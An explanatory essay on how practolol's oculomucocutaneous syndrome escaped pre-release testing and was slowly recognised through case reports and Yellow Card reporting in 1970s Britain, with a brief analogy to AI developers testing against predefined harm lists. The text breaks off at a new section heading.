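# Practolol's oculomucocutaneous syndrome and harms that no test was designed to detect

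## Practolol and the checks a new drug faced in Britain around 1970

Practolol is a beta-blocker, a type of drug that reduces the heart's workload. The British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) sold it from 1970 under the name Eraldin. In some patients, it damaged the eyes, the skin and the lining of the abdomen. No doctor had described that combination before, and it became known as oculomucocutaneous syndrome, from the Latin for eye, mucous membrane and skin. Reports of it reached the British regulator in 1974. Practolol went out of general use in 1975, after which only hospitals used it, for short-term treatment of abnormal heart rhythms.

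David Owen, a health minister, called these effects "unpredicted hazards" in an answer to an MP printed in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. It is harder to say whether anyone could have predicted them, or found them with the tests of the day. The question matters outside medicine too, because AI developers also test their products before release against a list of dangers drawn up in advance.

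### What a beta-blocker does

Adrenaline and its close relative noradrenaline prepare the body for effort by attaching to receptors, proteins on the surface of cells that set off a response inside. In 1948 the American pharmacologist Raymond Ahlquist proposed that these receptors fall into two groups, alpha and beta. When adrenaline attaches to the heart's beta receptors, the heart beats faster and harder and needs more oxygen.

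In angina, fatty deposits have narrowed the arteries that feed the heart muscle, so the muscle runs short of oxygen during exercise or strong emotion and the patient feels crushing chest pain. James Black, a physiologist who joined ICI in 1958, wanted to lower the heart's demand for oxygen. *Evolution of β-blockers* (Baker, Hill and Summers, 2011) traces his interest to his father's sudden death from a heart attack while Black was at medical school. A beta-blocker lowers this demand by occupying the beta receptor without switching it on, which keeps adrenaline out. Doctors soon found that the drugs also lowered blood pressure and could steady some disordered heart rhythms.

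Beta receptors are found in the airways as well as the heart, and pharmacologists now divide them into subtypes. About 80 per cent of the beta receptors in a healthy heart are beta-1. In the airways, beta-2 receptors help to keep the passages open, and a drug that blocks them can narrow the airways. This narrowing is dangerous for someone with asthma, and the drug also weakens the main rescue treatment for an attack, which works by stimulating the same beta-2 receptors. Propranolol, the most widely used beta-blocker when practolol appeared, binds about equally well to both subtypes.

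The aim was therefore a "cardioselective" drug, one that would block beta-1 receptors and leave beta-2 receptors mostly alone. The term somewhat overstates the effect, because selectivity is a ratio, and a large enough dose of a selective drug will block the other subtype as well. Baker and colleagues note that no beta-blocker in clinical use when they wrote was more than about 13 times as selective for beta-1 as for beta-2, and that doctors were still instructed not to give even the most selective ones to people with asthma.

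### How ICI came to sell practolol

Black started from dichloroisoproterenol, a compound that Eli Lilly, in the United States, had developed to open the airways. Lilly had found that it had unwanted effects on the heart, which were the effects Black was looking for. According to *Targeting the American Market for Medicines, ca. 1950s–1970s*, a history of ICI and a French competitor, his group made a derivative, pronethalol, which went into small trials in 1961. ICI launched it in 1963 as Alderlin, after its research centre at Alderley Park, near Manchester. Pronethalol turned out to cause tumours in mice, and ICI replaced it with the more active propranolol, which it launched as Inderal in 1965.

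Practolol came next, in 1970. Black, Duncan and Shanks (1997), in *Comparison of some properties of pronethalol and propranolol*, call it the first antagonist (blocker) selective for beta-1 receptors. They also note that the brand names Inderal and Eraldin are both anagrams of Alderlin with one "l" removed.

ICI's rival Ciba was selling its own beta-blocker, oxprenolol. *Oxprenolol and practolol*, an early notice in the *Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin*, reported that each manufacturer claimed its product was less likely than propranolol to bring on asthma or heart failure. ICI ran an advertisement in the form of a quiz in which doctors marked statements "right" or "wrong". One of the "right" statements was that Eraldin (practolol) was the only cardioselective drug of its type and "can be tolerated by asthmatics". In 1971, however, *The Lancet* printed a plea for caution about giving practolol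 to asthmatics.

The evidence that practolol worked was respectable but modest. *Clinical Evaluation of Practolol, a New Cardioselective Beta-blocking Agent in Angina Pectoris* (Sandler and Clayton, May 1970) compared it with propranolol in 15 patients. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew who was taking which drug. Practolol did not change how often the patients had angina or how much glyceryl trinitrate (the usual quick remedy) they took, but it did let them exercise for longer in tests. Given results like these, practolol appealed less for its strength than because it might suit patients for whom propranolol was too risky.

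Doctors prescribed practolol for angina, high blood pressure and disorders of heart rhythm. People live with angina and high blood pressure for years, and a patient who does well on a tablet for either may keep taking it indefinitely. A trial lasting some weeks covers only a small part of such treatment.

### The checks before sale

Britain's system for checking new drugs was still new in 1970 and was created in response to thalidomide. Doctors had prescribed this sedative to pregnant women, and thousands of children around the world were born with malformed limbs before its makers withdrew it in 1961. Until then no public body in Britain had reviewed the safety of most new drugs before they went on sale.

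An official sub-committee, whose advice appears in Hansard (1962), recommended that an expert body examine the evidence on a new drug's toxicity before it was used in clinical trials. The sub-committee called safety "relative, not absolute", because it depended on the disease as well as on the toxicity that emerged in the laboratory and in use. It gave the example of chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that doctors could justify using for typhoid fever despite its serious adverse effects.

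The government accepted the idea the next year. Under the plan recorded in Hansard (1963), the new Committee on Safety of Drugs would advise on whether a drug's toxicity tests were adequate before it went into clinical trials, and whether the trials were adequate before it went on general release. After release, the committee would collect information about adverse effects. People often called it the Dunlop Committee after its chairman, Sir Derrick Dunlop, an Edinburgh physician.

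The evidence that reached the Committee came from a fairly settled sequence of tests, which a member of the House of Lords described in Hansard (1964). Researchers gave the drug to animals, then to a few people, usually laboratory staff, to see whether it poisoned them. Clinical trials followed, to find out whether the drug worked and was better than existing ones, and the doctors running them watched for further signs of toxicity. Finally, somebody had to judge all the results together.

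Much depended on the animal studies. In a typical toxicity study, researchers dose groups of animals repeatedly, often with far more of the drug for their weight than a patient would take. They monitor the animals' health and growth, test their blood, and afterwards examine the organs for damage. The high doses are meant to reveal effects that would be rare or slow to appear at ordinary doses. Special studies look for particular harms, such as cancer, and their results could stop a drug, as happened with pronethalol after mice developed tumours. Researchers added more special studies with experience. When ICI planned its programme for propranolol in the mid-1960s, it included a study of whether the drug could deform a fetus, to satisfy the American regulator. Such a study would have been unusual for a heart drug a few years earlier, before the thalidomide disaster.

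The Committee had no legal power to keep a drug off the market. It relied on assurances of cooperation from the industry and the medical profession. Companies also had their own reasons to cooperate. ICI's medical department, for example, prepared a submission on propranolol partly as practice for dealing with the Americans. A minister explained in Hansard (1972) that the Committee did not normally name the substances companies had submitted.

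Many people liked this arrangement. In November 1970 a columnist in The Spectator (1970) praised it as cheap and effective, said it had not made one important mistake since it was founded, and complained that the government was replacing it with a bureaucracy. Practolol had gone on sale that year, and the columnist could not have known what harm it would cause. When harms take years to appear, a clean record is weak evidence that a system can prevent them.

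The licensing system of the Medicines Act 1968 replaced the voluntary scheme in September 1971. Companies then needed a licence to market a new medicine, and a new Committee on Safety of Medicines advised the licensing authority. Practolol had already entered the market under the voluntary scheme. Such products qualified for a "licence of right", which they received without a fresh review of their safety.

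### The Yellow Card

The Committee's remaining task was to collect information about adverse effects after a drug went on sale, and it started the Yellow Card scheme in 1964 to do this. A doctor who suspected that a drug had harmed a patient filled in a yellow card with details of the patient, the drug and the suspected reaction, and posted it to the Committee. The Committee's staff filed it with other cards about the same drug. If similar reactions accumulated, they investigated, and the Committee could warn doctors. Bill Inman, the doctor who developed the scheme, later built a different system to make up for some of its weaknesses.

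A card therefore records an opinion. When an MP asked Kenneth Robinson, then Minister of Health, to publish the Committee's latest information, he replied in an answer printed in Hansard that the first reports were suspicions and, without further investigation, no reliable guide to risk. The number of cards does not give the number of people harmed, because many doctors never send one. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many patients took the drug.

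For practolol, the more serious weakness was that reporting depended on a doctor suspecting the drug. If a patient on a heart drug developed a rash and the doctor treated it as an ordinary rash, they would not send in a card to report it.

### Reactions, events, signals and latency

Drug safety distinguishes adverse reactions from events. An *adverse reaction* is a harmful effect that a drug is suspected or has been shown to have caused. An *event* is anything noteworthy that happens to a patient, recorded whether or not anyone suspects the drug. If a man taking tablets for high blood pressure falls and breaks his leg, the fracture is an event. It becomes a suspected adverse reaction only when someone wonders whether the tablets made him faint. The Yellow Card scheme collects suspected reactions, so it depends on someone making that connection.

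A *signal* is information that suggests a new link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to deserve checking. It may be a cluster of Yellow Cards or a single well-described case, and many signals are not confirmed. *Latency* is the time from first exposure to the start of the harm. Short trials miss harms with a long latency, and doctors are less likely to suspect a drug that a patient has taken for, say, two years without trouble.

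### Two ways to miss a harm

Pharmacologists class an adverse reaction as Type A if it follows from the drug's known action and Type B if it does not. In a Type A reaction, that action is too strong or occurs in the wrong place, as when a beta-blocker slows the heart too much or narrows an asthmatic's airways. Such reactions usually get worse as the dose rises, and pharmacologists can often predict them. The hazards in ICI's quiz were all Type A: heart failure, low blood pressure, slow heartbeat and narrowed airways. Type B reactions, such as an allergy to penicillin, tend to be rarer and harder to foresee. The practolol syndrome is Type B, since other drugs that block the same receptors have not produced it.

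This classification covers only how a drug does its damage. For judging a system of tests, it is more useful to know what the testers were looking for. An *unanticipated harm type* is a kind of harm that nobody had listed to test for. A *missed harm of a known type* is a harm whose kind was on the list, but which the tests failed to detect.

Thalidomide is the usual example of an unanticipated harm type. According to The Spectator's *Living with Drugs*, no control system of the time would probably have stopped it, because nobody was then thinking of drugs as a cause of fetal abnormalities. "Nobody" is an overstatement, since researchers had already deformed animal embryos with chemicals. But companies did not routinely test new sedatives for that effect, so thalidomide still fits the definition, which depends on the harms that were routinely tested for.

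Halothane, an anaesthetic that ICI sold from the 1950s, caused a harm that was missed at first even though it was of a known type. Anaesthetists already knew that chloroform could poison the liver, so they had reason to look for liver damage in anything that replaced it. The early studies of halothane were reassuring, and it became clear only after very wide use that the drug could, in rare cases, destroy the liver. Pharmacologists would call this a type B reaction because it could not be predicted from halothane's anaesthetic action, but liver damage was still an obvious thing to check for.

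If a test designed to detect liver damage misses it, a larger or longer test of the same kind may find it. But if nobody was looking for a particular harm, testing more animals or patients helps only when somebody also records effects that no one asked about.

The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest, because it depends on how broadly one writes the list. If the list includes "damage to the eye", a long-familiar heading, practolol's effects look like a known type of harm that the tests missed. But in 1970 nobody had listed its particular pattern of damage to the eyes, skin and abdomen. Much of the disagreement over whether earlier tests could have caught practolol arises because people start from different descriptions of the harm.

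The main dates are these:

- 1963: Britain sets up the Committee on Safety of Drugs.
- 1964: The Yellow Card scheme begins.
- 1970: ICI launches practolol as Eraldin.
- 1971: Licensing under the Medicines Act begins.
- 1974: Doctors and the regulator recognise the syndrome.
- 1975: Practolol goes out of general use.

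## Case reports: how doctors recognised a new syndrome

In the early 1970s, a doctor who suspected a drug of causing harm could report it privately to the Committee on a Yellow Card, or write to a medical journal, where other doctors would see the account. An account of one patient is called a case report, and one of several patients is a case series. The doctor describes the symptoms, the test results and what happened when the treatment changed, but has no comparison group of similar people who did not take the drug. Doctors pieced together practolol's syndrome from such papers and letters, most of them in the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*.

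### Rashes and aching joints, 1972 to 1973

On 20 May 1972, about two years after practolol went on sale, *The Lancet* published a letter by M. G. Rowland and C. J. Stevenson, "Exfoliative dermatitis and practolol". In exfoliative dermatitis, the skin over most of the body turns red and peels off in scales. The condition is serious, but it has many causes, including eczema, psoriasis and many other drugs, so readers of a single letter had little reason to expect anything unusual from practolol.

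The following February, *Practolol-induced drug eruption* (Assem and Banks, 1973) described an illness that resembled systemic lupus erythematosus, or lupus. Assem's field was allergy, and a "drug eruption" is a rash caused by a medicine. In lupus, the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, commonly causing rashes, painful joints and fever.

*Systemic Lupus Erythematosus Syndrome Induced by Practolol* (Raftery and Denman, 1973), published in May, described three more patients with a lupus-like illness. Raftery was a cardiologist and Denman an immunologist, both at Northwick Park Hospital in Harrow. All three patients were taking practolol for angina, at different doses, and had developed a rash, fever and joint pain, especially in the small joints of the hands. Their blood showed signs of inflammation and was positive in two standard tests for lupus, one of which detects antibodies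 against the nuclei of the body's own cells.

Raftery and Denman had two reasons to blame practolol. The patients got partly better when they stopped taking it, although they needed steroids to recover adequately. Doctors also already knew that several drugs could bring on a lupus-like illness, most notably procainamide, another heart drug.

Lupus caused by a drug was already a known type of harm. This precedent made the diagnosis easier to accept, but it also made the illness look familiar. Raftery and Denman had identified the right drug, but their summary of the illness mentions neither the eyes nor the abdomen. A doctor who read it carefully would have learned to watch patients on practolol for aching hands and a rash, but it gave no reason to ask them about dry eyes.

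### A rash that dermatologists could recognise, 1974

A year later two dermatologists, Felix and Ive (1974), wrote to the *British Medical Journal*. Their letter, *Skin reactions to practolol*, appeared on 11 May and cited the *Lancet* letter of 1972. Four weeks later, on 8 June, the journal printed another letter, also headed *Skin reactions to practolol* (1974), from Peter Wright, an eye specialist at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. More letters followed in the autumn, including S. A. Ismail's "Practolol and the eye".

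The first large series, *Cutaneous and Ocular Reactions to Practolol* (Felix, Ive and Dahl, 1974), appeared on 9 November. It reported 21 patients with rashes caused by practolol, seen over the previous two years. That is about one new patient every five weeks, among all the other patients who come to a skin clinic with rashes. Three of the 21 also had lasting eye damage.

Some of the rashes resembled eczema, some the skin changes of lupus, and others lichen planus, a disease that produces itchy, flat-topped purplish bumps. Felix and colleagues also saw a red, scaly, psoriasis-like rash that they called "highly characteristic". This was the paper's most useful observation, because dermatologists who learned to recognise the rash could pick out new patients by sight and ask which tablets they were taking.

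Danish doctors soon described the same rash in more detail. *Aggravation of Psoriasis and Occurrence of Psoriasiform Cutaneous Eruptions Induced by Practolol* (Søndergaard, Wadskov and colleagues, 1976) covered eight women and four men in Copenhagen, aged 43 to 72. Ten took the drug for angina and two for high blood pressure. Five of the twelve had the psoriasis-like rash, with dry, red, scaly patches on the trunk and the outer sides of the limbs and thickened skin on the palms and soles. Under the microscope it partly resembled early psoriasis. Unlike psoriasis, it itched a good deal, began to fade within days of the last tablet and was gone after three weeks.

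Improvement after stopping a drug suggests that the drug caused the problem, but many rashes clear up by themselves. A stricter test is to give the drug again, which pharmacologists call rechallenge. Five of the Danish patients volunteered, and in all five the skin trouble returned within half a day to three days. These relapses are hard to explain as coincidence, although the patients and doctors knew what was being tested and nobody took a placebo for comparison.

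Three of those five volunteers had had psoriasis for at least 20 years before taking practolol. On the drug, their psoriasis got worse and stopped responding to treatment. Doctors gave two of them higher doses of methotrexate, a powerful drug that suppresses the immune system, but it did not help. All three improved after they stopped taking practolol. Because these patients already had psoriasis, their doctors had had no obvious reason to suspect a new cause when it flared up.

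Søndergaard and colleagues did not rechallenge the two patients whose skin had peeled extensively. They also stopped offering rechallenge to patients with eye symptoms once they realised that the eye damage might be permanent. As a result, the evidence from rechallenge is strongest for the skin, where the harm was reversible, and much weaker for the organs that were most severely damaged.

### The abdomen, December 1974

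On 21 December 1974, *The Lancet* published a paper by P. Brown and colleagues, including Alan Read, a specialist in liver and bowel diseases. The paper's title described sclerosing peritonitis as "an unusual reaction" to practolol.

The peritoneum is a thin, slippery membrane that lines the abdominal wall and covers the organs inside, so the loops of bowel can slide over one another. In sclerosing peritonitis, it thickens and turns into scar tissue. *Secondary Abdominal Cocoon Syndrome Due To Chronic Beta-Blocker Use*, a 2020 case report, describes how the scar can wrap around part of the bowel in a tough sheet. The bowel then becomes blocked repeatedly, which causes pain and often leads to several operations. Some people with the condition have no symptoms.

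Doctors had known of the disease since 1907, according to *Sclerosing Peritonitis* (Merkle and Wörnle, 2012), which describes it as rare, slow to progress and often fatal. Today the main risk factor is peritoneal dialysis, which treats kidney failure by running fluid into the abdomen to draw out waste.

The rarity of the disease helped Brown's group connect it to practolol. Most surgeons never see a case, so chance is a poor explanation when several patients with the disease turn out to be taking the same new drug. Dry eyes in several patients on a heart drug would be weaker evidence, because many people of that age have dry eyes anyway. This reasoning does not require rechallenge, which would have been dangerous, and useless for a scar that takes months to form.

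Other doctors could check their own patients as soon as they read the paper. Early in 1975 *The Lancet* printed three letters from separate groups, all headed "Sclerosing peritonitis and practolol". Ive, the dermatologist who had helped to describe the rash, signed one of them.

### The eyes, March 1975

The fullest description came from the eye clinic. In *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration*, Wright (1975) reported 27 patients with eye disease due to practolol and, in the subtitle, called the condition "oculomucocutaneous syndrome".

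The damage affected the tears, the conjunctiva and, in the worst cases, the cornea, which is the clear layer at the front of the eye. The conjunctiva is the moist membrane that covers the white of the eye and lines the eyelids, forming a pocket where it folds back from the lid on to the eyeball. A film of tears keeps the cornea and conjunctiva wet and smooth.

The patients produced too few tears. The surface of the eye dried out and became inflamed, a condition called keratoconjunctivitis sicca, and the eyes felt gritty and sore. Doctors can measure the shortage with Schirmer's test, hooking a strip of filter paper over the lower eyelid to see how far tears soak along it in five minutes. Søndergaard and colleagues used the test to assess their twelve Danish patients. Seven complained of dry, painful eyes, and four had keratoconjunctivitis sicca. None had damage to the cornea.

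Wright also found changes in the conjunctiva itself. In places its cells had turned into a different type, a process called metaplasia. Scar tissue had formed in the membrane and shrunk. Up to this point the patient may still see well, because the cornea is clear.

Other diseases that scar the conjunctiva show how this can eventually threaten sight. *Peripheral Ulcerative Keratitis as a Manifestation of Drug-Induced Cicatrizing Conjunctivitis* lists the usual changes: the pocket behind the eyelid becomes shallower, the lid sticks to the eyeball, and the edge of the lid turns inwards. The lashes then scrape the cornea at every blink, and there are too few tears to protect it. The cornea may ulcerate or grow a hard, skin-like surface, and either change makes it lose its transparency.

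Three of Wright's 27 patients suffered profound loss of vision, though most kept good sight. The patients' symptoms and visible signs of disease improved after they stopped taking practolol, but in most of them tear flow did not return to normal. The eyes recovered less completely than the skin. The rash was an inflammation that left little behind when it subsided, whereas the conjunctiva and the peritoneum had scarred, and stopping the drug could not undo the scarring.

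Wright also found problems outside the eye. Some of the 27 had rashes, ulcers in the nose and on other moist membranes, or peritonitis. Some had pleurisy, an inflammation of the double membrane around the lungs. Others had fluid behind the eardrum or damage to the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals. No earlier paper had brought so many of these problems together. A doctor who saw any one of them could now check for the others.

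### The chest, 1975 to 1978

Even this list was incomplete. Pneumotox, a website that catalogues lung disease caused by drugs, cites Wright's paper as its earliest report of fluid around the lungs in patients who had taken practolol. Letters specifically about this problem began to appear in *The Lancet* at the end of 1975, after the drug had gone out of general use.

In July 1977, Erwteman, Braat and van Aken, in *Interstitial pulmonary fibrosis*, described a woman with scarring in the lung tissue and called it a new side effect of practolol. That December, Read and J. D. Davies, who had both worked on the peritonitis paper, and other doctors reported on six patients who had had surgery for practolol peritonitis. All six had become short of breath, with extensive thickening of the pleura and abnormalities in the lung tissue. A year later, Hall, Morrison and Edwards (1978), in *Pleural fibrosis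 after practolol therapy*, also reported scarring of the pleura.

The December report shows what doctors can learn by following patients after treating the original problem. A surgeon who relieved a blocked bowel and discharged the patient would have had no reason to examine the lungs some years later. The full description of the syndrome took shape slowly, with more than six years between the first letter about peeling skin and the paper by Hall and colleagues.

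### Why the pattern was hard to see

General practitioners or heart specialists usually prescribed practolol. If the drug caused problems elsewhere in the body, the patient went to a different clinic, where the doctor saw one part of the illness and knew several more common explanations for it. The table lists the specialists these patients would probably have seen and what those doctors might reasonably have thought.

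| Part of the body | What practolol could do | Likely specialist | More familiar explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Red, scaly, itchy rash | Dermatologist | Psoriasis, eczema, lichen planus |
| Joints | Aching hands, with fever and a rash | Rheumatologist | Lupus |
| Eyes | Dryness, scarring of the conjunctiva | Ophthalmologist | Ordinary dry eye, pemphigoid |
| Abdomen | Thickened peritoneum, blocked bowel | Surgeon | Scars from an earlier operation, cancer |
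| Ears | Inner-ear damage, fluid behind the eardrum | Ear, nose and throat surgeon | Ageing, infection |
| Chest | Pleurisy, scarring, breathlessness | Chest physician | Infection, heart failure |

Most of these explanations were sensible. A heart patient who becomes breathless probably has a failing heart. Even scarring of the conjunctiva, which is unusual, had a known cause in pemphigoid, a disease in which the immune system attacks the moist membranes. *Ocular cicatricial pemphigoid* (Stan, Diaconu and colleagues, 2020) describes three patients with the disease whose eyes went through much the same stages, from severe dryness and inturned lids to permanent loss of vision. Wright cited work on how to diagnose pemphigoid, and an eye specialist who had not heard about practolol could easily have settled on that diagnosis.

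The long latency also made the drug harder to suspect. In ten of the twelve Danish patients, symptoms began only after 10 to 26 months of treatment. Even a rash did not quickly raise suspicion. Of the eleven Danish patients with skin trouble, nine kept taking practolol for at least three months after it began, and one of them for two years. If their eyes were also affected, the continued treatment may have added to irreversible damage.

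The psoriasis-like rash and publication in a general medical journal seem to have overcome this separation. The rash was distinctive enough for a dermatologist to connect it with the drug, and some patients had it alongside their eye disease. The letter by Felix and Ive appeared in the *British Medical Journal*, which went to doctors of every specialty. An eye surgeon who read only ophthalmology journals would have missed it.

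### What the reports could establish

By the time the Danish series appeared in 1976, the case reports were strong evidence that practolol caused the syndrome. Separate groups in Britain and Denmark had described the same rash and eye disease. The rash cleared when patients stopped the drug and flared up when they took it again. Sclerosing peritonitis was so rare that a cluster among practolol users was unlikely to be due to chance. The combination matched no known disease. Gathering this evidence did not require a controlled trial or a count of the people who had taken the drug.

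Case reports were less reliable in showing whether other beta-blockers caused the same syndrome. Søndergaard and colleagues warned that related drugs, including propranolol, might have similar effects, and the *British Journal of Ophthalmology* printed an editorial with the broad title *Beta-blockers and the eye* (May 1976). The concern was reasonable. One 72-year-old man's eyes became dry and gritty while he was taking oxprenolol, recovered when he stopped the drug and got worse again when he restarted it. But the full syndrome occurred only with practolol, and many patients harmed by practolol later took other beta-blockers without trouble. Oxprenolol may well have caused the man's dry eyes, but his case was not evidence that it caused the scarring disease Wright had described.

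The 2020 report on the "abdominal cocoon" linked sclerosing peritonitis in a 64-year-old man to propranolol, which he had taken for three years. But he also had cirrhosis, a clot in the portal vein and a history of bowel obstruction. With only one patient and no rechallenge, there is no good way to tell whether the drug contributed.

Above all, case reports, like Yellow Cards, could not show how often practolol did harm. Wright's paper described 27 patients, which would be about one user in 370 if 10,000 people had taken the drug, or one in 37,000 if a million had. Even if the number of users were known, the calculated rate would be too low, because it would leave out everyone with eye damage whom Wright did not know about.

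The proportions within each series are not a better guide either. All 27 of Wright's patients had eye disease, seven of the twelve Copenhagen patients complained of eye symptoms, and three of the 21 patients in the paper by Felix and colleagues had lasting eye damage. These figures differ largely because the doctors found their patients in different ways and counted different things. People with damaged eyes go to eye clinics and people with rashes go to skin clinics, while a patient who took practolol for years and stayed well had no reason to appear in any of the papers.

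## Yellow Card reports and the regulator's response

In principle, the Committee on Safety of Medicines was better placed than any clinic to recognise practolol's syndrome, because it could receive Yellow Cards from both the dermatologists who saw the rashes and the eye surgeons who saw the eye damage.

*Drug Safety Control in the UK* (1971), published a year after practolol went on sale, called voluntary reports and intensive hospital monitoring the "third safety net". Two-thirds of the Committee's nine full-time doctors and three pharmacists reviewed companies' applications to test or sell drugs, which left about four people for everything else. Hospital monitoring could not contribute much, since most people on practolol took it at home.

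### What the Committee knew before the first warning

David Owen, the health minister, told MPs in an answer printed in Hansard that the Committee learned of possible skin and eye disorders in June 1974, the month of Peter Wright's letter in the *British Medical Journal*. Owen said the Committee had received earlier reports of reactions to practolol, but that these were "not of a nature to cause serious concern". Alfred Morris, a junior health minister, gave a fuller account in a Commons debate, describing the number of skin and eye reports by July 1974 as low (Hansard, 1976).

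Neither minister said how many of the early cards concerned the eyes, the figure that would best show where the system failed. If there were none, doctors had not suspected the drug and the Committee had nothing to find, but a dozen would mean that staff had overlooked a pattern in what doctors reported. Owen's words fit both possibilities, because a card about sore, dry eyes could easily have seemed too minor to worry anyone.

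The ministers also differed over who had discovered the syndrome. In April 1976 Owen said, according to Hansard, that the Committee had received the reports during its routine monitoring of all drugs, which gives the Yellow Card scheme the credit. Four months later Morris credited specialists who had warned ICI after noticing new types of skin and eye reaction almost exclusively in patients who had taken practolol. The Committee's chairman, Sir Eric Scowen, then held a meeting in July to discuss the specialists' reports.

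Morris's version fits the dates of the published letters better. *Within-drug comparison for Prescription-Event Monitoring (PEM)* (Kubota, 1996) also concluded that the Yellow Card scheme had failed to give an early warning, and that the reaction was missed for almost four years after practolol went on sale. This is fair for the syndrome as a whole, although doctors had published reports of rashes and a lupus-like illness in 1972 and 1973.

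### The cards that followed the publicity

The Committee received 460 reports on practolol in 1974. Morris said that ICI's warning letters of July and October had prompted doctors to send more. For several years afterwards, ministers gave MPs running totals.

| Received by | All reports | Eye | Skin | Sclerosing peritonitis | Deafness | Minister and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 1976 | about 1,000 | 510 | 670 | 64 | not given | Moyle, Hansard |
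| April 1977 | 1,350 | 795 | 750 | about 120 | 90 | Moyle, Hansard |
| 30 November 1977 | 1,623 | not given | not given | not given | not given | Moyle, Hansard |
| 30 November 1978 | 2,185 | about 1,130 | 1,256 | 197 | 309 | Moyle, Hansard |
| May 1979 | about 2,300 | not given | not given | not given | not given | Vaughan, Hansard |
| 1 February 1981 | about 2,450 | not given | not given | not given | not given | Vaughan, Hansard |

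The Committee received 562 reports in the year to November 1978, more than in all of 1974, although practolol had been out of general use for three years. Many of these reports described old injuries. Roland Moyle, a health minister, said in the December 1978 answer in Hansard that most of the 2,185 suspected reactions, which means at least 1,093, had occurred in or before 1974. Since the Committee received only 460 reports in 1974 and apparently few before that, doctors must have reported several hundred of these reactions after 1974.

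Newspapers helped to find some of the others. Sydney Tierney, a Birmingham MP, told the Commons in the August 1976 debate that he had known of only one affected constituent until the *Sunday Mercury* ran an article, and then soon found six more. A local action group had found another 60 people across the West Midlands, most of whom had not connected their illness with practolol until they read about it in the press. Some may have been mistaken, but 60 is a large number for one region when the Committee had only about 1,000 reports from the whole country.

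The publicity probably produced false reports too. Moyle warned that practolol might not have caused all of the skin and eye conditions, which could also arise on their own. Reports of deafness more than tripled in the 19 months to November 1978, while skin reports rose by about two-thirds. Many people with heart disease are old, and hearing loss is common in old age, so a doctor who had read that practolol could damage the ear would easily have found deaf patients who had taken it. Some of the new reports were probably genuine cases reported late and others coincidences, but we can't tell from the totals how many there were of each.

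Reports of deaths also increased. In July 1976 Owen said that 14 patients who had received practolol had died (Hansard, 1976). Surgeons had found damage to the gut in 12 of them. The other two had exfoliative dermatitis, but had also been taking other drugs. The number of reports mentioning a death reached 36 by May 1979 and 40 by February 1981.

Owen also told MPs that practolol sales amounted to about 250,000 patient-years, where one patient-year is one person taking the drug for a year. That total does not establish how many people took the drug, because 100,000 people taking it for two and a half years would give the same figure. Tierney, however, spoke of more than 250,000 people who had each taken it for at least a year. The final count of Yellow Cards works out at about one per 100 patient-years, and the 197 reports of peritonitis at about one per 1,270. These are reporting rates,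 and the true rates of harm could have been higher or lower.

### Why a scheme based on suspicion can fail

A simple formula shows why the number of cards can rise steeply without any change in the number of people harmed:

cards = *N* × *s* × *r*

Here *N* is the number of people harmed, *s* is the share of them whose doctor suspects the drug, and *r* is the share of suspected cases that a doctor reports. If a drug has harmed 1,000 people, and doctors suspect it in 2 per cent of cases and report a quarter of those, the regulator receives five cards. If a warning letter raises *s* to 60 per cent, the regulator receives 150 cards for the same 1,000 patients. If *s* is zero, it receives none, whatever the value of *r*.

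Bill Inman, who had developed the Yellow Card scheme, concluded that it gave effective early warning but occasionally failed because of under-reporting. In *Postmarketing surveillance of adverse drug reactions in general practice* (1981), he also pointed out that general practitioners prescribed more than 80 per cent of medicines, so any new method would need their support. Under-reporting can mean either that doctors suspect the drug but do not send a card (low *r*) or that they never suspect it at all (low *s*).

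Doctors still fail to report reactions that they have recognised. *Visual Impairment Owing to Adverse Drug Reaction*, a British study, looked at 17 patients with permanent loss of vision that their doctors had attributed to a drug. Only seven cases had definitely been reported on a Yellow Card. Five had not been reported, and it was unknown whether the other five had. Doctors had reported only one of the seven permanent cases blamed on ethambutol, a tuberculosis drug, perhaps because they saw little point in reporting its well-known damage to the optic nerve.

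With practolol, the bigger problem was probably that doctors seldom suspected the drug. Gerard Vaughan, a later health minister, acknowledged in Hansard in 1979 that symptoms could even begin after treatment had ended. A doctor who then checked the patient's list of medicines might no longer find practolol on it.

Officials at first responded by encouraging more reporting. In April 1976 Owen said that practolol showed how important it was for doctors to report their suspicions. Tierney said that the Committee had criticised general practitioners for not following official advice about the drug, and Moyle referred him to a paragraph in the Committee's annual report for 1975. Encouragement and criticism may raise *r*, but they do little to prompt a report from a doctor who thinks a patient simply has dry eyes. By August Morris was describing a scheme to record any symptom in patients on a new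 drug, whether or not their doctors suspected a link. Inman later built a system on that principle.

### Could the scheme detect a reaction that took four years?

Ronald Mann, a former director of the research unit that Inman founded, went back to the original cards three decades later. For *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction* (2007), he obtained anonymised copies of all 201 reports of sclerosing peritonitis in patients treated with practolol and used them to work out the latency of the disease.

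The average was 201 weeks, or nearly four years, with a range of 26 to 606 weeks and a standard deviation of 130 weeks. Mann found no cause other than practolol that could account for all or most of the cases. He concluded that the Yellow Card scheme "could detect this ultra long-latency adverse reaction".

His figures show that the scheme could collect reports of a very slow reaction. If the patient with the longest latency started practolol when it first went on sale in June 1970, the illness began in early 1982, long after the drug had left general use. Unlike a short trial, the scheme let doctors send in a card about any drug at any time.

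But collecting reports of a known reaction is easier than discovering it. The Committee had 64 reports of peritonitis by September 1976, 21 months after *The Lancet* published the paper linking the disease to practolol, so more than two-thirds of Mann's 201 cards must have arrived after that. By then, surgeons who found a thickened peritoneum had good reason to ask whether the patient had taken practolol. Some cards may have preceded the paper, since Morris said that reports of the peritonitis reached the Committee at around the time of its January 1975 warning. Mann's summary gives the dates when patients fell ill but not when the cards arrived, and only the arrival dates could show whether the scheme had detected the problem independently.

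The long latency excuses some of the delay. If a patient started practolol in June 1970 and developed peritonitis after the average interval, the illness would have begun in April 1974. The paper in *The Lancet* came out that December. No reporting system could have given a strong warning of peritonitis years earlier, though one that doctors used more readily might have picked up the faster cases. Latency excuses less of the delay for the eye and skin reactions, since many of those patients fell ill much sooner.

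The average may also be slightly misleading. Mann could study only the cases that doctors reported, and a link is easier to miss when the patient stopped taking the tablets long ago. It is also hard to date the onset of a disease that scars the bowel slowly, and a doctor may have had little evidence beyond the patient's memory of when the pain began.

### Counting an illness that has no name

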